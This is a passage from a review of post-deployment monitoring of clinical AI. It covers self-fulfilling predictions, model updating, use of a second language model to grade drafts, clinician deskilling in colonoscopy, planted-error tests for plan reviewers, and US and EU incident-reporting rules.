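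Ordinary monitoring would not detect this harm, because the prediction and the outcome agree. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can discriminate well after its introduction while decisions based on it harm patients. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes, and so is useless for decisions. Steady calibration is therefore poor evidence that a model used to guide treatment helps patients.

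### Estimating what would have happened without treatment

Before choosing a remedy, a hospital can test whether predictions influence outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that gives a yes or no answer after a limited number of cases and can be repeated later. If predictions do influence outcomes, the hospital needs a way to estimate the risk patients would face without treatment.

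One approach is to monitor only untreated patients. Feng and colleagues show that this works if treated and untreated patients with the same prediction would have had the same risk without treatment. That is often doubtful, because doctors notice signs of illness that the model doesn't use. The method can also detect a change if the untreated patients' risk differs from the others' by a constant amount. For example, if untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% have always had a true risk of 25%, a rise to 35% still shows a change.

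This approach places no direct burden on patients, but it leaves few high-risk patients to monitor. In one of Feng's simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. This considerably delayed detection when the model became less accurate mainly for the patients at highest risk. In another simulation, doctors changed whom they treated at the same time as the risks changed, and the chance of detecting the change fell by 30%.

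Analysts can also model the treatment decision. Suppose doctors treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients, and 8 of the 20 untreated patients develop sepsis. If every flagged patient had the same chance of treatment, each untreated patient represents five patients, so an estimated 8 × 5 = 40 of the 100 would have developed sepsis without treatment. In practice, that chance varies, so analysts estimate it for each patient from the record and weight the patients accordingly. The result is wrong if doctors acted on something that nobody recorded. It is also unstable if almost everyone receives treatment, because one untreated patient may then represent 100 others. The analysis itself adds no risk for patients, but they could be harmed if the hospital acts on a wrong estimate.

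*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score's guidance from some patients. This is the most reliable way to learn the untreated risk, but also the hardest to justify, because more of those patients may become ill. Suppose a hospital withholds the guidance for 100 patients like those in the sepsis example, and their doctors don't treat them early. About 40 would develop sepsis instead of 20, and the hospital could estimate the untreated risk to within about 10 percentage points. With only 10 patients, there would be about 2 extra cases, but the hospital could not reliably distinguish a risk of 40% from one of 20%.

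The actual harm would probably be smaller, because doctors would recognise and treat some of these patients without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues look for the holdout size that best balances the harm to these patients against the benefit of a better score for everyone else. They prove that the total harm can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the population size, so a population eight times as large has only about four times the harm. This doesn't settle whether withholding the score is fair, because the patients who are harmed are not the ones who benefit.

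A trial that randomises whole wards or hospitals to use the model or not would show whether it helps patients, which matters more than whether its predictions match the outcomes. But Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### How updating can make a model worse

The Australian study supports updating a decaying model. Retraining every three or six months raised the mean AUROC to about 0.89 and cut the average bed error from 7.4 to between 4.0 and 4.5. Retraining every six months worked about as well as every three. However, nobody had used the predictions to treat patients, so the predictions had not altered the outcomes used to test the model.

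If the hospital recalibrates the sepsis model to match the 20 observed cases, the model will predict a 20% risk for the next 100 similar patients. If doctors treat early only when the predicted risk is above 30%, they will no longer treat these patients early, and 40 will develop sepsis. The next update will raise the predicted risk again. In the ECMO example, retraining lowers the predicted survival from 9% to 0%, so the hospital continues to exclude these patients even if better technology could now save them.

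*Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a simulation with 130,000 intensive care admissions in which using a model to guide care gradually made the model's predictions less valid. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the same danger in its title.

Even without treatment effects, the right update depends on what caused the drift. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue against recalibrating before looking for that cause. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* implies that if a laboratory has changed its units, the hospital should correct the data rather than retrain the model. If a hospital starts to admit sicker patients, a good model already predicts higher risks for them, and someone who mistakes the change in patients for a prevalence shift may raise the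 predictions a second time. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026) cites research in which this confusion made calibration worse.

Frequent updates can also mask a problem. In Feng's simulations, retraining delayed alarms, partly because the model sometimes adapted before the chart had enough data to signal. The delay is harmless if the update fixed the problem. But if the same outcomes are used for both retraining and monitoring, the monitoring is no longer an independent test of the model.

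In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues updated their model whenever the test detected a shift. They report that during the pandemic this raised the AUROC by 0.44 over leaving the model unchanged. Because the maximum AUROC is 1, a gain that large would require the unchanged model to have scored 0.56 or less, at best barely better than guessing, although it had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diseases. The figure may be a misprint, so it is poor evidence for automatic updating. They also found that training for too long made the model lose patterns it had learned earlier.

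### Monitoring language models with a second model

A clinician has to check a discharge letter drafted by a language model against the patient's record, because the letter isn't a single prediction that can be compared with an outcome. Such checks are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the drafts against written criteria.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that both the drafting model and the model that judges its drafts can change. The drafting system changes when its developer updates the model or the hospital edits its instructions or record templates. The judge changes when its own developer updates it or somebody revises the grading criteria. If the average grade falls, the drafts may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter.

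A hospital can check whether the judge has changed by regularly having it regrade a fixed set of drafts that clinicians have already graded, similar to the fixed test cases for contouring software. If those grades stay the same while the grades for new drafts fall, the drafts or the patients have probably changed. Clinicians also have to review new drafts, because the fixed set can't show whether the judge is reliable for today's patients.

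Clinicians should check drafts that the judge accepted as well as ones it rejected. Suppose a hospital's judge accepts 95% of drafts and rejects 5%. Clinicians check a random sample of each and find serious errors in 4% of the accepted drafts and 60% of the rejected ones. The estimated rate of serious errors across all drafts is then 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 60% = 6.8%. More than half of the faulty drafts are among those the judge accepted, and the hospital would have missed these if it had checked only the rejected drafts.

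Two reviews recommend further safeguards. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends recording every judgement, revalidating the judge regularly and running a silent trial on real cases before the judge can influence care. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends that hospitals lock the judge's version and repeat the full validation before any update. These proposals are sensible, but neither review shows how many harmful errors they would catch.

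*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a working system that combines graded test cases, user feedback and technical monitoring. Its developers cut running costs by 20% to 30% without a measurable loss of quality. They measured quality with their own grading criteria, so they could have missed a new kind of error that the criteria don't cover.

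Retraining is risky for language models too, because patient records increasingly contain text generated by other models. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), researchers trained successive models on text from earlier ones. The models became more confident about synthetic text, but their perplexity on real clinical notes rose 45-fold, meaning they were much worse at predicting the next word. Real records still contain a lot of human writing, so any decline in a hospital would probably be slower. A hospital could still miss the decline if it tested an updated model only on recent notes, so it should also keep a test set of notes known to be written by people.

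## Keeping reviewers able to detect failures

Most ways of monitoring software need clinicians who can do the work without it, because somebody has to redraw the sample contours, grade the discharge letters and recognise a bad plan. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that supervisors would lose such skills once machines did the work. The most direct clinical evidence on this comes from colonoscopy.

### Fewer adenomas found without AI in Poland

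During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Some hospitals use software that marks suspected growths on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the same endoscopists still did many examinations without it. Their detection rate without it fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

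*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes AI-driven loss of skill as starting to happen, and cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, was more cautious, warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the Polish result.

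The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres with more room for other patients. The same 19 endoscopists did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients came from waiting lists and may have had fewer adenomas. The endoscopists may also have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them.

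In the second period, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations even with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Either fewer adenomas among the new patients or less careful inspection by busy staff would explain both low figures.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, a drop that could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

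If AI did cause the fall in detection, the endoscopists may still have their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. Endoscopists affected in this way would need a reason to search carefully, rather than the practice that would help someone who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma.

### Results after the software had gone

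*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian endoscopists, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
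| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced group's apparent gain almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which endoscopist did each examination. Three endoscopists who started with below-average rates did very few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced group, the results are still compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points.

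The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish ones still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once endoscopists stop using the software, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. But their study could have missed a loss limited to small growths. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

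*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers a situation more like the Polish one, because the hospital had the software in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. In 4,712 examinations of matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. The study covered only one hospital, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the software.

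Experienced endoscopists therefore seem unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill, but they may plausibly perform somewhat worse on days without the software. These studies provide little evidence about radiotherapy, where the software draws the whole outline and the physician may go months without drawing one.

### Seeing a failure and hearing about it

Trainers can tell people that a machine sometimes fails, or let them work with it while it fails. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two methods in a study of 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that it might fail.

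Participants who had experienced the missed alarms later monitored the process more closely and made fewer omission errors. They did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, and they made as many commission errors as the others, plausibly because they had learned that silence could be misleading but had not seen a wrong diagnosis. With only 24 participants, though, the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

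Training for plan reviewers should therefore include the failures they need to catch. Seeing the software leave out a kidney, for example, does not teach a reviewer to recognize a prostate target with a 3 mm margin. The best time for this training is probably before reviewers form habits, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that people's first experiences with a system strongly influence how they use it later.

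*Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to make such training a condition of using the Radiation Planning Assistant. New users would review test plans, several of them with known errors, and could start using the assistant only after catching every error. If they missed any, they would receive more training, and the developers would add any missing items to the checklist.

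A test like this can only roughly separate weak reviewers from strong ones. If it contains five errors, a reviewer who catches 67% of errors on average has a 14% chance of finding all five (0.67⁵). A reviewer who catches 90% has a 59% chance, so if passing requires finding all five, about four in ten good reviewers would fail. The test takes a few hours per user, plus the work of preparing new plans, because people remember the old ones.

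### Practice without the software

Clinicians can also keep their skills by regularly working without the software. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a shift of skills is not harmful in itself. An endoscopist who spends less effort on spotting polyps may examine hidden folds of the bowel more thoroughly. They propose that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off and track performance with and without it separately. Nobody yet knows how much practice is enough.

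Such practice may harm patients if the software would have helped them. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. The detection rate rose by 4 percentage points at sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others. If a clinic with the same benefit did 100 examinations without AI, about four more patients with adenomas would leave with none found. For endoscopists like the experienced Norwegians, who found no more polyps with AI, the harm might be close to zero.

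Radiotherapy clinics can avoid this drawback by practising on old scans. A physician could draw one set of contours a month from scratch and then compare it with the software's. In the head and neck study, drawing contours by hand took a median of 55 minutes per patient. The clinic could also use these independent contours to detect automation bias.

A lighter form of practice is for reviewers to judge the case before seeing the machine's answer, so that they can notice when they disagree with it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes three designs by Buçinca and colleagues for this purpose: the computer shows its advice only on request, only after the user's first decision, or only after a delay. Answering first reduced clinicians' deference to AI in some experiments but did not prevent it among the dermatology physicians.

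For contours, judging first could cancel the time saved. Reviewing and correcting the software's outlines took 17 minutes. Drawing everything by hand first would bring the total to about 72 minutes, longer than working without the software. Doing this for one patient in ten would raise the average from 17 to about 22 minutes. For the other patients, the physician could mark only the top and bottom of the target before opening the software's outline, and a physicist could write down the expected margin before opening the plan. Each step takes about a minute, but neither has been tested in a clinical trial.

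### Selected cases and limited workloads

A clinic can also ask reviewers to spend more time on the cases most likely to contain a fault. The other cases then get less attention, so this helps only if the selection is good. Suppose 10 of 100 plans are faulty and a reviewer has 1,000 minutes. With 10 minutes per plan, the reviewer catches 60% of the faults, or six. If software instead selects 30 plans for 20 minutes each, just under 6 minutes remain for each of the other 70. Suppose the reviewer then catches 80% of faults in the selected plans and 40% in the rest. The reviewer will catch more than six faults on average only if the software selects more than five of the ten faulty plans.

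| Faulty plans among the 30 selected | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 6.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 6.0 |
| 3 of 10, no better than chance | 5.2 |

With these invented detection rates, even a fairly good selection brings only a small gain. Reviewers may also miss more failures in the unselected cases, just as readers in the earlier mammography experiments found fewer of the cancers that the computer had not marked. A clinic that selects cases should therefore also fully review a random sample of the unselected ones.

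Limiting reviewers' workload gives them time for every case. In the experiments with the simulated flight display, people caught far more of the faults that the software missed when they had no other tasks. But in the prescribing experiment, interruptions had no clear effect on automation bias, so preventing them may not be enough. In the checklist studies, trainees reported spending less time on each plan than experienced physicists did, and they caught fewer errors, though their inexperience may also explain this.

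Keeping reviewers able to detect failures takes staff time, some of which automation can free up. The automated workflow in Heidelberg cut preparation time by more than an hour per plan on average. If a clinic used 15 of the minutes saved for an undisturbed review, it would still save time on most patients. It has to protect those minutes, because otherwise managers may fill them with more patients.

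### Planted errors in live work

Airport security services test their staff during ordinary shifts. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial. If the screener lets the bag through, it displays a message that they missed an artificial threat. The software records each result, so supervisors can see what share of these threats each person catches.

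The artificial threats may also keep screeners alert, because they make targets less rare and give immediate feedback. In the laboratory experiment with luggage images, volunteers missed far fewer targets when half of the pictures contained one. A clinic could not come close to that rate. If one real plan in 200 is faulty and the clinic adds one planted error for every 50 plans, about 2.5% of the plans that reviewers see will contain a fault, instead of 0.5%. Most of the benefit would probably come from the feedback, since reviewers otherwise seldom learn what they missed.

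Measuring individual reviewers would be slow, because a physicist sees far fewer plans than an airport screener sees bags. If a physicist catches 8 of 10 planted errors in a year, the true detection rate could be from about 44% to 97%. Catching 80 of 100 would still leave a range of 71% to 87%. A clinic would do better to pool the results of all its reviewers and compare detection rates for different kinds of error. This could show, for example, that reviewers catch wrong prescriptions but miss wrong margins.

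A missed artificial bomb adds no danger, because it exists only in the image. A planted margin error could reach a patient if staff mistook the test plan for a real one. A clinic would need at least these safeguards:

1. Staff plant the error in a copy of an old plan under an invented patient's name, never in a plan awaiting treatment.
2. The record system blocks the copy from every treatment machine. The block must not depend on anyone remembering that the plan is a test.
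3. The system reveals the error as soon as the reviewer approves or rejects the plan, before a colleague acts on it.
4. Someone who is not reviewing plans keeps a list of the tests and confirms each day that staff have closed them all.
5. The clinic excludes the copies from its control charts and from any data used to retrain the software.

The invented name makes the test safer but less realistic, since a reviewer may recognise it or notice that the patient has no appointment. Planting errors in real patients' plans would avoid this problem, but someone could be injured if the block failed even once. That risk is hard to justify when copies can provide most of the same information. The main drawback of copies is the time needed to review them. Most participants in the checklist studies needed less than 30 minutes per plan, so 20 tests a year would take each reviewer up to 10 hours.

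*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes similar tests for anyone who works with AI. It recommends a debriefing after each test, because people may draw the wrong lesson. For example, a physicist who missed a planted error might start to flag sound plans. Staff who still rely too heavily on the AI would take a course on checking its work. If staff regularly miss dangerous mistakes, the employer might change how the decision is made or, in extreme cases, remove the AI.

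### Interface changes, training and manuals

The physicists in Court and colleagues' test failed to check margins reliably. The participants then discussed what might work better and ranked six proposals by how effective they expected each to be. Nobody has tested this ranking.

| Rank and proposal | How it could prevent a wrong margin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Default margins for each institution | Users seldom have to type a margin | A wrong default affects many plans |
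| 2. Alert when a user changes a default | The user can correct a slip at once | Users may learn to dismiss it |
| 3. Checklist | Reminds the reviewer to look | Does not make a margin easier to measure |
| 4. Automated verification | A program compares the margin with the standard | Programs draw margins slightly differently |
| 5. Realistic expectations from training | Users know that the error is likely and hard to see | Reaches only those who attend, and they forget |
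| 6. Warning in the user guide | Informs careful readers | Many users do not read it |

Automated verification probably deserves priority over a checklist for margins, because even the physicists who looked at the margins could not judge them reliably.

There is some evidence for ranking training and manuals low. Nealon and colleagues asked participants in the checklist studies whether they had gone through all the training material, which included videos about possible errors and how to detect them. Only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the trainees said they had. (There were eight physicists, so the 60% figure means some probably did not answer.) These participants had volunteered and been told to review everything, so busy clinic staff may well read less. Everyone who enters a margin has to use the form, so a safeguard there also reaches people who never open the training material.

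Interface design can also affect whether people correct an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A reviewer who has to restart the whole workflow to change a margin may be tempted to accept a doubtful margin. But developers have to program and test interface changes, and a hospital that buys its software can only ask the manufacturer to make them.

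### Removing an entry and choosing a default

If users enter the margin for every plan, someone has to check it each time. With a stored default, a clinic can check the number thoroughly once, for example by having two people compare it with the written directive and measure it in a finished test plan. Reviewers can then concentrate on the few plans with a different margin.

Suppose a clinic makes 1,000 plans a year, users mistype the margin in one plan out of 200, and reviewers miss 40% of these errors. On average, two patients a year then receive a plan with the wrong margin. If the default is suitable for 900 plans and users type the margin only for the other 100, the average falls to 0.2.

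But a wrong default would affect about 75 plans a month, and the default prevents 1.8 wrong plans a year. If staff take a month to discover the error, the default reduces the expected number of wrong plans only if the chance of a wrong default in any year is below 2.4% (1.8 ÷ 75). If they take a year, 900 plans are wrong, and the chance has to be below 0.2%. The initial check is therefore essential, and staff should repeat it after every software upgrade and every change to the directive. The software should also record who changed a default and require a second person's approval.

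Another risk is that a user may forget to change a correct default for a patient who needs a different margin. The plan then contains the clinic's usual margin, so it looks normal to a reviewer. The alert that Court and colleagues propose would not help, because it appears only when somebody changes the default. Kisling and colleagues had the same concern about default prescriptions. The order form could reduce the risk by including questions about the conditions that call for a different margin and leaving the margin field blank when one applies, so that the user has to enter a number.

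## Who must monitor, and what incident reports miss

A clinic that stores a default margin must decide who will recheck it after the next software upgrade. Every kind of monitoring requires deciding who is responsible, because the manufacturer, the hospital, the department and the clinician each see only part of what the software does.

### What each party can see

| Party | Can see | Usually can't see | Well placed to find |
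|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The program, its test results, complaints from many sites | Patients' outcomes, local settings | A fault in a new version |
| Hospital | Outcomes, alert counts, changes to its other systems | Whether other hospitals have the same problem | A rule that still uses an old drug code |
| Department | Its own protocols and corrections | Faults too rare to recur there | A wrong default margin |
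| Clinician | The patient | Patterns across patients | A result that doesn't fit the patient |

Suppose contouring software fails badly in one patient out of 2,000. A department that treats 500 patients a year will have such a failure about once every four years and will probably take it for a one-off. If 200 such departments use the software, it fails about 50 times a year, and the manufacturer could see the pattern. But the manufacturer learns of these failures only if the departments notice and report them, as the London hospital did when the software outlined only part of the oesophagus.

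Local faults create the opposite problem. Nobody outside Brigham and Women's could have known that the hospital had changed its code for amiodarone. The manufacturer of a commercial alert would not know about such a change either, and its own tests would still pass.

### A report needs someone to notice

Most formal safety systems depend on incident reports. Under the American medical device rules in *21 CFR Part 803* (2024), the time limit for reporting begins when somebody "becomes aware" of a reportable event. A hospital becomes aware when its medical staff obtain information about the event. If nobody notices a failure, the time limit never begins, and leaving the failure unreported doesn't break the rule.

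An invented example shows how this distorts the record. A loud fault occurs 100 times, and staff notice 90 cases and report half of them, producing 45 reports. A silent fault occurs 1,000 times, and staff notice 20 cases and report half, producing 10. The silent fault is ten times as common but produces less than a quarter as many reports. If the hospital persuades staff to report everything they notice, reports rise to 90 and 20, but 980 silent failures are still missing. Encouraging reporting is worthwhile, but it can't replace looking for failures.

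Incident reports also describe single cases, while some faults, such as poor calibration, show only across many. In an example from *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a device predicts an 80% risk of disease for each of 100 patients and only 30 have it, but no single patient's case would have justified a report.

They also describe a hypothetical triage tool that works so poorly that doctors ignore it. The doctors have no reason to call this a malfunction, so the manufacturer and the regulator never hear about it.

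### Device reports and recalls

Babic and colleagues searched the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) main database of device reports for a set of 823 AI-enabled devices and analysed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). The paper states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%, but its table of product types shows that any four devices could have accounted for at most 82%. Only 48 reports carried the FDA's code for radiotherapy planning systems.

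*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found a similar concentration, with reports for only 36 of 691 devices. The other devices may be safe, little used or faulty in ways nobody has noticed. The database can't show which, partly because it doesn't record how often hospitals use each device.

The reports also lack details an investigator would need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. Without the location, a regulator can't tell whether ten reports come from ten hospitals or from one with a local data fault.

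Some silent failures do appear in incident reports. Two reports concerned a patient-monitoring platform that had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. In another case, an analysis of a patient's heart scan was wrongly negative. As in Panama, symptoms exposed the error, here only after the patient developed serious chest pain and had another scan. The manufacturer traced the error to an analyst's mistake rather than to the software.

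Recalls give a partial check on the reports. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) matched 903 devices with the American reports and with manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no report or notice for 826 of the devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, and about half of those (22) had no report or notice. The matching relied on product and company names, so it may have missed some, and a manufacturer can find a fault in its own tests before any user does. Still, an absence of reports is weak evidence that a device works.

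*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recalls, which involved 60 of 950 devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, so wrong results do sometimes lead to recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. This fits faults present from the start better than gradual decay, although many of the devices were too new to have had late recalls. The study excluded software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so its figures could omit silent faults that were corrected through such updates.

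### What radiotherapy departments report

Radiotherapy has unusually good incident reporting. The UK Health Security Agency's *Safer radiotherapy* report for 2024 and 2025 analyses 25,831 voluntary reports, of which 97% concerned events with little or no effect on patients. Pooling reports reveals trends that a single department might miss. For example, the contribution of equipment and IT failures rose from 10.3% in 2021 to 17.0% in 2025.

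The number of reports per provider ranged from 12 to 2,242, a 187-fold difference that provider size probably doesn't fully explain. The agency regards high numbers as a sign of a mature reporting culture, so a provider with 12 reports may be small, very safe or not looking for incidents.

The UK Health Security Agency's *Safer Radiotherapy* analysis for December 2025 to March 2026 shows which events people find. The largest group, 667 of 4,277 reports, concerned taking images at the treatment machine, and 63% of these involved an equipment or network failure. Staff easily notice when a scanner stops working. Only 94 reports (2.2%) were mainly about outlining targets and organs. Departments take images far more often than they draw contours, which explains part of the difference, but staff at the treatment machine are also unlikely to recognise a plausible contour in the wrong place. Seven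 of the nine most common ways of detecting an event were in the treatment stage, well after the contours and margins are set.

The American equivalent is RO-ILS, a national system for learning from radiotherapy incidents. In July 2025, ASTRO, the radiation oncology society that co-sponsors it, counted more than 780 enrolled facilities, about 31% of the country's total, and 45,942 reported events. *Technical Note: Use of automation to eliminate shift errors* cites an analysis of 396 of the most serious reports, 44% of which involved approving a problematic plan, giving the wrong instructions for moving the patient, or moving the patient wrongly. The reports of approved but problematic plans show that such systems can record a failed review, provided someone notices the problem later.

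Incident reports also include errors made by automation. ASTRO's *RO-ILS Celebrates 10 Years* (2024) lists a case study in which automatic image alignment matched the wrong vertebra. Such a case is useful for training, but it can't show how often the same error goes unnoticed.

### Duties in the United States

American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide for regulatory staff, gives the deadline as 30 calendar days, or five working days if the problem needs urgent action. Hospitals must report suspected device-related deaths to both the agency and the manufacturer, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, and have 10 working days to do so. They must also report serious injuries, normally to the manufacturer, but reporting malfunctions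 is voluntary. A hospital that finds and corrects a dangerous automated contour before treatment therefore has no duty under these rules to report it.

The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make to a model, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This gives the regulator some control over updates, such as retraining on new data. But a model's performance can also decline because a hospital's patients, laboratory tests or codes have changed, and none of those changes needs the FDA's permission.

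The agency is still working out how to deal with performance in real use. In September 2025 it asked for comments on how to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance over time, the law firm Covington (2025) reported. The questions covered performance measures, monitoring infrastructure and the use of human expert review, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, so it creates no duties.

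Some clinical software is exempt from medical device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support for health professionals is not a device if, among other conditions, it does not analyse medical images and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Contouring software is not exempt, because it analyses scans. The thyroid reminder in Boston probably would be, in which case no device rule would require anyone to report its failure.

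This exemption relies on clinicians to catch wrong advice, which many failed to do in the experiments on prescribing and diagnosis. Clinicians also can't review the basis for a reminder that never appears.

Babic and colleagues suggest that labels could help, citing a US health department rule that calls for "model cards", similar to nutrition labels, for predictive tools in certified record software. Developers can use a label to state which patients they tested a model on, so a hospital with different patients knows to be careful. But Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a label can't show whether a model has started to drift.

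### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices for as long as the devices are in use. They must report serious incidents to the authorities, as well as any significant increase in less serious ones. The duty to report increases is better suited to silent failures because it concerns a trend, but someone still has to recognise the incidents that make up the trend.

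The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems. Three of its articles matter most here:

- Article 14 requires manufacturers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It names automation bias, and says that the people in charge should be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output.
- Article 26 applies to deployers, such as hospitals. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system according to the manufacturer's instructions, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.
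- Article 72 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, including data from deployers.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. The deadline for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The earlier date in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), 2 December 2027, is for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, says AI-enabled medical devices will have to comply with both the AI Act and the device regulations.

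Article 14 recognises automation bias in law, but making people aware of it is a weak remedy, as the prescribing experiment showed. Article 26 may do more because it gives named people the authority to act, but its effect will depend on the manufacturers' instructions. If these require only that users "monitor performance", a hospital could comply without counting missed cases.

### Professional guidance and hospital practice

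Professional bodies ask for more than the law does. *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.b*, on tests of treatment machines, recommends that departments track errors and equipment failures instead of relying on personal judgement, and join a group that shares such reports. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published non-binding guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI. It recommends continuous quality monitoring and voluntary, anonymised reporting of AI safety events. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' rule on approving contours makes one person accountable for each patient, but it does not make anyone accountable for spotting patterns across patients.

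ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, found in a national survey that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, Healthcare Dive reports. About 15% of all hospitals (21% of 71%) therefore used predictive AI without evaluating or monitoring it after its introduction.

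The 79% figure probably overstates how thoroughly hospitals monitor their models. It can include a hospital that monitors only one model in ten, and fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models. The hospitals also reported on their own practice, and the figure doesn't show whether they compared predictions with outcomes or only asked users for their opinion. Three quarters of hospitals shared responsibility for evaluation among several groups, which may bring in more expertise but could also lead each group to assume that another is monitoring the models.

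### Can small hospitals do this work?

A small hospital may have no data scientist and too few patients to measure a model's accuracy. The survey found predictive AI in half of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, and in 80% of other hospitals. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) quotes the survey's description of a "persistent digital divide". A strict duty to monitor every model locally could widen that divide, and patients in small hospitals would lose whatever benefit the software brings.

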